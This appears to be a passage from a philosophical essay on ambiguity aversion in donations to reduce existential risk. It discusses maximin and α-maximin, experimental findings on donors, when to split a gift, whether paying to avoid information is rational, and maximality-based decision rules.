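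Treating donors as a group may not fully restore concern for the state of the world. Suppose 19 million donors each choose between the gift and the clinic, and that their effects add up. If they all give to reduce the risk, they lower it from 20% to 1% under A and achieve nothing under B. If they all give to clinics, they do good worth 0.076 under both functions. Maximin applied to their joint effect still picks the clinics, because the worst case is 0.076 for the clinics and 0 for the gift. That leaves the world at 0.876 under A, when it could have been at 0.99. Making the group larger removes the conflict between donors, but the group can still care more about what it achieves than about how things turn out.

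### The long-run effects of near-term gifts

The clinic in the example does exactly 4 billionths of good, but we can't be so precise about the effects of real near-term gifts. We may know from trials how many children a clinic will save, but no trial has measured the consequences of those children growing up, working, voting and perhaps having children of their own. Greaves and colleagues remark that near-term gifts involve enormous ambiguity about the further future, no less than gifts to reduce existential risk and plausibly more.

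Suppose these later effects could add or subtract up to 5 billionths, so that the clinic's total effect is between −1 and 9. If the donor judges by her own effect and leaves the estimates for the other gift at 0 and 10, maximin ranks the clinic last. But she should treat both gifts alike. If the gift against existential risk may also have side effects of up to 5 billionths in either direction, its lowest estimate is −5. Under maximin, the clinic is then ahead again, but both gifts are worse than doing nothing. So even strong aversion to ambiguity about her own effect doesn't justify near-term giving unless the donor has a reason to ignore later effects.

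People usually argue that the unknown good and bad effects of an action cancel out. This is plausible for effects on the weather, because nothing suggests that acting is more likely to cause a storm than not acting. It is less plausible for effects on population size or economic growth, where people have specific arguments on both sides and can't agree on how to weigh them.

World-directed maximin handles this case better. Under function A, the gift against existential risk adds at least 5 billionths even with the worst side effects, whereas the clinic might make the world worse by 1. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill concluded that neither ignorance of long-run effects nor ambiguity aversion undermines their argument for focusing on the far future. A donor who worries about the state of the world can accept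 that conclusion much more easily than one who worries about her own effect on it.

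## Choosing the degree of aversion, splitting gifts and learning more

A donor who is averse to ambiguity about her own effect still has to decide how averse to be. The $1 million pandemic gift, with estimates of −2, 0, 1, 5 and 46 billionths, is worth 22 billionths under α-maximin if the weight w on the lowest estimate is 0.5, and nothing if w is about 0.96. Research on pandemics can improve the estimates, but it can't settle which w she should use, because w reflects her attitude to ambiguity.

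### Whose attitude to use

According to Buchak, the donor could use her own attitude, the attitude of the people she is trying to help, or a single attitude that everyone should have when choosing for others.

She can find her own attitude by imagining Ellsberg's bets. She might be equally happy to bet on red from the unknown urn or from an urn with 40 red balls out of 100. If she thinks the unknown urn could contain any proportion of red balls, she treats her chance of winning as 1 − w, so her w is 0.6. If she takes seriously only proportions from 0.3 to 0.7, she treats it as 0.7 − 0.4w, so her w is 0.75. The pandemic gift is worth 17.2 billionths when w is 0.6 and 10 billionths when w is 0.75. If she allows every proportion, she should refuse the gift only if she would swap the unknown urn for one with about four red balls in 100, which hardly anyone would do.

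However, a person's feelings about a $100 bet are a strange basis for decisions about other people's survival. Mogensen discusses Buchak's version of the principle that we should defer to other people's attitude to risk when we choose for them. In this version, if we don't know their attitude, we should be as cautious as is reasonable. Buchak puts the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half.

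This principle concerns risk, but a donor could borrow the five-to-one limit for ambiguity. Suppose she treats her five estimates as equally likely and uses rank weights that give the worse half five times the weight of the better half, which means raising probabilities to a power of about 2.6 instead of squaring them. The gift is then worth about 0.4 billionths, and at a ratio of a little over six to one it is worth nothing. If she instead uses α-maximin and gives the lowest estimate five times the weight of the highest, w is 0.83 and the gift is worth 6 billionths. The same five-to-one ratio gives very different values under the two rules, so she can't carry a degree of aversion over from one to the other.

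Mogensen doubts that respect for other people's attitudes can guide choices about extinction at all. One of Mogensen's examples is a lottery with 100 tickets and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who are equally rich and equally cautious:

| Ticket drawn | Option E: Afryea | Option E: Beom-seok | Option F: Afryea | Option F: Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $0 |
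| 90–99 | $5 million | $1 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 100 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F. It gives Afryea $1 million for certain, and it gives Beom-seok, who will probably get nothing either way, a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, the sums are the same under E and F, and only who gets which can differ. Someone who cares about how good the outcome is has no reason to prefer F. So we have to look at each person's prospects, not at the total, if we want to respect people's attitudes.

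Someone who will exist only if humanity survives doesn't have prospects of this kind, because she has no level of welfare in the outcomes where she never exists. The same problem arises for ambiguity, since α-maximin needs an expected welfare for her under each probability function. To avoid this problem, a donor must count only the people now alive.

The remaining possibility is that one attitude is correct. People who maximise expected value think it is no aversion at all. Buchak thinks there may be a good case for requiring some caution when choosing for others, but doesn't say how much. Until someone settles this, a donor will learn more by working out the w at which her decision changes than by trying to fix w exactly. If that w is 0.96, she can be fairly unsure of her attitude and still know what to do.

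### What donors do

Buchak expects that following people's actual attitudes would often lead to ambiguity aversion, because many people have it. In *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving*, Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes (2022) measured how common it is in a sample of 1,506 people chosen to represent the UK population. They excluded those who failed more than one attention or comprehension check, which left 1,245. Of these, 34% valued a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn less than a bet on the known one, 47% valued them equally, and 19% valued the unknown one more.

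The participants had also earned 75p by filling in questionnaires. In the main part of the experiment, they could give some or all of it to one of two real charities. One did something reliable, such as deworming children or handing out bednets. The other worked on pandemics, nuclear war or AI, where the chance of success is small and hard to quantify. Across all versions of this choice, 36% gave something, and 85% of those donors chose the reliable charity.

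Neither ambiguity aversion nor risk aversion predicted which charity participants chose. Among the 307 donors in the main analysis, each extra point of difference between a person's prices for the two urns, on a scale from 1 to 25, changed the probability of choosing the uncertain charity by 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5. Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes call the effect negligible or absent. This slightly overstates the result, because the data are still consistent with a gap of up to about 13 percentage points between two people whose price differences are 10 points apart. When participants later saw only one charity, 36% gave to a reliable one and 23% to an uncertain one, and ambiguity aversion again made no detectable difference.

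The donors may not have thought the uncertain charities were very uncertain. In a follow-up, 101 other people rated how likely each charity's work was to succeed, from 0 to 10. The uncertain charities averaged 4.1 to 4.3 and the reliable ones 5.9 to 7.4. If the donors judged the charities similarly, they weren't turning down a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, so their choices are weak evidence of how people treat such chances.

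Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, tested whether people use ambiguity as an excuse to keep their money. They invited 200 people to a laboratory near Lyon and analysed the answers of 178. First they found the donation that each participant considered as good as receiving €10 herself, which averaged about €25. Then they offered lotteries that paid either €10 to the participant or the equivalent donation to a charity, and asked what sure payment would be equally good. The chance of winning was either 50% or unknown. The average answers, as a percentage of the prize, were:

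| Lottery pays | Sure payment goes to | 50% chance | Unknown chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 47 | 43 |
| Participant | Charity | 75 | 73 |
| Charity | Charity | 45 | 40 |
| Charity | Participant | 36 | 33 |

Participants valued a gamble for themselves much more highly when the alternative was a sure donation, whereas someone who makes no excuses should give the same answer in the first two rows. The gap was 28 percentage points when they knew the chance (ordinary risk) and 30 when they didn't (ambiguity), which is not a significant difference. This suggests that they used uncertainty as an excuse, and used ambiguity about as much as ordinary risk.

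The evidence is weaker for lotteries that paid the charity, which are more like a gift that may achieve nothing. The gaps were 9 and 7 points, but they shrank to 3 and 1, and were no longer significant, when Garcia and colleagues left out 71 people who would not give up €10 even for a €30 donation. Including these people exaggerates the effect, because the experiment understated how large a donation they would want, but leaving them out probably understates the effect, because they are the most likely to make excuses.

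The third row is the most useful for setting w, because the participants had no money of their own at stake. Their answer fell from 45% of the prize to 38% when they knew nothing about the chance of winning. If the value of a lottery is proportional to that chance, they treated the unknown chance as about 42.5%. That corresponds to a w of about 0.57 if they considered every chance from 0 to 1. At that w, the pandemic gift would be worth about 18 billionths. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that typical aversion is far below the 0.96 needed to reject the gift.

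These findings can't show which attitude is right. Even a donor who wants to defer to the people she helps can't assume they are ambiguity averse, since two thirds of the British sample weren't, and Britain may not be typical of the eight billion people now alive. But she can use Garcia and colleagues' method to check her own motives, comparing the pandemic gift first with keeping the money and then with another donation of the same size. If the estimate of −2 bothers her only in the first comparison, she is probably using it as an excuse to keep the money.

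### When to split a gift

Someone who maximises expected value has no reason to divide a small gift between charities, unless returns diminish quickly or one charity's work affects the other's. Someone averse to ambiguity can have a reason to divide it, and Buchak works out when.

In her example, a donor has $200 for charities A and B. Every $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on whether the charity's approach works. Let a be the probability that A's approach works, and b the probability that B's does. Giving everything to A is then worth 2 + 2a, giving everything to B is worth 2 + 2b, and giving $100 to each is worth 2 + a + b. If each probability might be either 0.25 or 0.75, there are four possible combinations:

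| a | b | All to A | All to B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The charities may rely on rival theories, so that the donor knows one probability is 0.25 exactly when the other is 0.75. Then only the first two rows are possible. Splitting is worth 3 for certain, while giving everything to one charity is worth 3.5 − w under α-maximin, so she should split if w is above 0.5. She should often split even if B is slightly worse. For example, if b is 0.05 lower in both rows, splitting is worth 2.95 for certain, which is still better than giving everything to A when w is above 0.55.

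If both probabilities can be low together, splitting doesn't help an ambiguity-averse donor. With all four rows possible, every option is worth between 2.5 and 3.5, and she should be indifferent between them whatever her w is. She worries about having the wrong probabilities, and here they can be wrong for both charities at once. Two pandemic projects that both depend on competent governments are likely to have this problem. It can arise even if the charities succeed or fail independently once the probabilities are fixed, though that independence would be enough to make a risk-avoidant donor split.

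Whether a donor can split her gift can determine whether she should give at all. Suppose she can't tell whether openness or secrecy about dangerous research is safer. A project that promotes openness would lower existential risk by 10 billionths if openness is safer, and raise it by 2 billionths if secrecy is. A project that promotes secrecy would raise the risk by 2 billionths if openness is safer, and lower it by 10 billionths if secrecy is. Under maximin, she should refuse both, because each could raise the risk. But if she gives half her money to each, she lowers the risk by 4 billionths either way. This assumes that the effects add up. If the two groups lobby the same government for opposite laws, their efforts may cancel out.

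Splitting also makes less sense for a donor who is averse to ambiguity about the state of the world rather than about her own effect. Everyone else's gifts are then part of her baseline. If other donors have already given far more to A than to B, she should put all her money into B to hedge their collective bet. If the baseline risk is so ambiguous that her gift can't change which probability function is worst, she should fund whichever project does the most good under that function. A large foundation, or all donors acting together, may move enough money for splitting to make sense again.

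### When learning more makes the choice worse

A donor who uses maximin may expect to lose by receiving free information, whereas a donor who uses a single probability function never expects to, because she can always ignore it. This difference is a central part of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's criticism of ambiguity aversion in general in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Their draft *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) sets out the examples, using another of Ellsberg's urns.

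The urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player wins $10 if her bet is right:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Value under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | $3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | $6.67 |

Offered the last two bets, she chooses "red or yellow". Someone then draws a ball and tells her that it isn't yellow, and she can change her bet. Before she learned this, the probability of black was exactly 1/3. If the 80 unknown balls are all red, it is still 1/3, but if they are all yellow, the ball must be black. The new information has therefore widened the probability of black to anywhere from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of red is anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Her bet now wins only if the ball is red, which might be impossible, so she switches to "black or yellow".

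She has abandoned her plan, although nothing surprising has happened. She would have won on yellow with either bet, so "not yellow" was the only news that could matter. Milder aversion doesn't help, because under α-maximin she makes the same switch for every w above 0.5. She switches partly because she updates each probability function separately and keeps them all. If there were no red balls, the chance of hearing "not yellow" was only 1/3, so hearing it should make her doubt that possibility, but under maximin she can't doubt it just a little.

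A player who doesn't foresee the switch can lose money for certain. If she pays a small fee for the "red or yellow" bet and then switches, she ends up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when she could have had "black or yellow" for free. A player who foresees the switch will pay up to $3.33 not to hear the news, because if she doesn't hear it, she keeps a bet worth $6.67 instead of one worth $3.33.

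A donor could face the same choice. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the next pandemic to threaten humanity will come from a laboratory accident, and she does not know how the remaining probability divides between deliberate attacks and natural outbreaks. One project protects against attacks and natural outbreaks, and another protects against accidents and natural outbreaks. Under maximin, she prefers the first. If a study then rules out natural outbreaks, she should switch to the second. If she foresees this switch, she should be willing to pay to stop the study.

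The player could instead resolve to stick to her plans, but that leads to a different problem. Suppose that she can pay $3 in advance to win on yellow as well, and that she will choose between black and red only after hearing that the ball isn't yellow. If she pays, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67. If she doesn't pay, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth $3.33. So she pays, and later bets on red. If the price had been $4, she would have refused to pay and later bet on black. But by the time she picks a colour, she faces the same choice in both cases, so she is basing her bet on a sunk cost.

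Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if the person would not be embarrassed by it once someone explained what it leads to. They think the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiments fail this test. In their view, people have a habit that works well when somebody else can manipulate the odds, and they misapply it to urns that nobody is manipulating. This explanation gives donors a limited defence of caution, because a charity that supplies its own estimates has an interest in their decision, and so they have reason to distrust its favourable figures. That distrust justifies shrinking the estimates rather than being averse to ambiguity.

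A special issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009) printed the criticism together with several replies. In one of them, Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the examples but denies that they are embarrassing. According to Siniscalchi, a theory can fully have only two of these three features:

- It allows any attitude to ambiguity.
- People ignore possibilities that are no longer open.
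- People carry out the plans they made.

Siniscalchi gives up the third and assumes that people foresee their own changes of mind. Under this assumption, a player who refuses information does so to keep control of her later choice, not because she is averse to information. If she could bind herself to a plan in advance, information could never make her worse off, because she could plan to ignore it.

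Siniscalchi illustrates this with a variation on the urn. Without information, the player can bet on "black or yellow" or on red alone, so she can secure $3.33. With information, she could plan to bet on yellow if the ball is yellow and on red if it isn't, which is worth $6.67. But if she hears "not yellow", she will prefer black to red, so unless she can commit to her plan, she again ends up with $3.33 and gains nothing from the information.

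Hanany and Klibanoff instead propose keeping the third feature and giving up the second. Their rule allows a person's updated beliefs to depend on her earlier plan. After paying the $3, for instance, the player keeps only the probability functions under which at least a sixth of the balls are red. If the fee had been too high to pay, she would have kept them all. Siniscalchi finds nothing inconsistent in this but shares some of the critics' unease, because two people with the same evidence could see different amounts of ambiguity.

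Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion have failed to present the usual urn choices as rational. He proposes that people facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices instead of avoiding ambiguity. What counts as robust depends on context, so he thinks a rational person may break the usual rules of consistent choice.

Siniscalchi's reply works as a defence of coherence, but it is less persuasive for a donor, who would be spending money meant for other people. The money she pays to stop a study does nothing about pandemics under any probability function. She would do better to commit herself before the results arrive, for example by signing an agreement that states which project gets the money after each possible finding. She may later want to break the agreement, but she won't have spent money to avoid learning the results.

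### Leaving some options unranked

A donor can avoid choosing w by using her set of estimates only to rule options out, rather than turning it into one value. Under the maximality rule, she excludes an option if some other option is better on every probability function. Under E-admissibility, she excludes an option unless it is best on at least one function. Al-Najjar and Weinstein don't extend their criticism to preferences that leave some options unranked.

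The openness and secrecy projects show how the rules differ. Let the donor also have the option of paying for hospital ventilation, which lowers the risk by 3 billionths on either theory:

| Option | Openness is safer | Secrecy is safer | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness project | 10 | −2 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Secrecy project | −2 | 10 | Permitted | Permitted |
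| Ventilation | 3 | 3 | Permitted | Excluded |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | Excluded | Excluded |

Both rules exclude doing nothing, because ventilation is better on both theories. E-admissibility also excludes ventilation, because however the donor divides her confidence between the theories, one of the other two projects is worth at least 4 on average. Under maximin, however, she should choose ventilation. If she can split her money between openness and secrecy, she gets 4 on both theories, so maximality excludes ventilation too.

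When the estimates for a single gift disagree in sign, neither rule gives an answer. The donor may make the pandemic gift, because it is better than nothing on three sets of assumptions, or keep her money, because that is better on one. The sizes of the estimates don't matter, so she could still do either if the lowest were −0.001 and the highest 46,000. Someone who thinks maximin is too cautious may find this too lax, since it also lets the donor ignore an enormous expected benefit because of a trivial possible harm.

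Choices that are each permissible can also be bad in combination. Suppose she is offered the openness project today and the secrecy project tomorrow, with separate money for each. If she considers them one at a time, she is permitted to refuse both, even though funding both would lower the risk by 8 billionths on either theory. To avoid this, she has to judge the two decisions as one plan.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen applies the maximality rule to effective altruists' priorities, allowing for the unforeseeable long-run effects of every gift. Mogensen concludes that no compelling decision theory takes both the long run and our deep uncertainty seriously and still supports effective altruists' usual rankings of causes.

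The problem gets worse if a donor allows for unawareness, meaning possibilities she hasn't thought of and so can't put in any row of her table. A gift might help or harm through a mechanism nobody has described. As with long-run side effects, if she allows enough for this, even a gift that looked safe, such as ventilation, could turn out to be harmful. She should then do nothing if she follows maximin, whereas any of her options is permissible under maximality.

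She can still compare similar gifts. If two teams do the same kind of work and one does it more cheaply, most unforeseen effects will be the same for both, so they cancel when she compares the teams under each probability function. The cheaper team may be better by 1 billionth on all of them, even if neither team is better than doing nothing on every function. Maximality then excludes the more expensive team but leaves open whether she should give at all.
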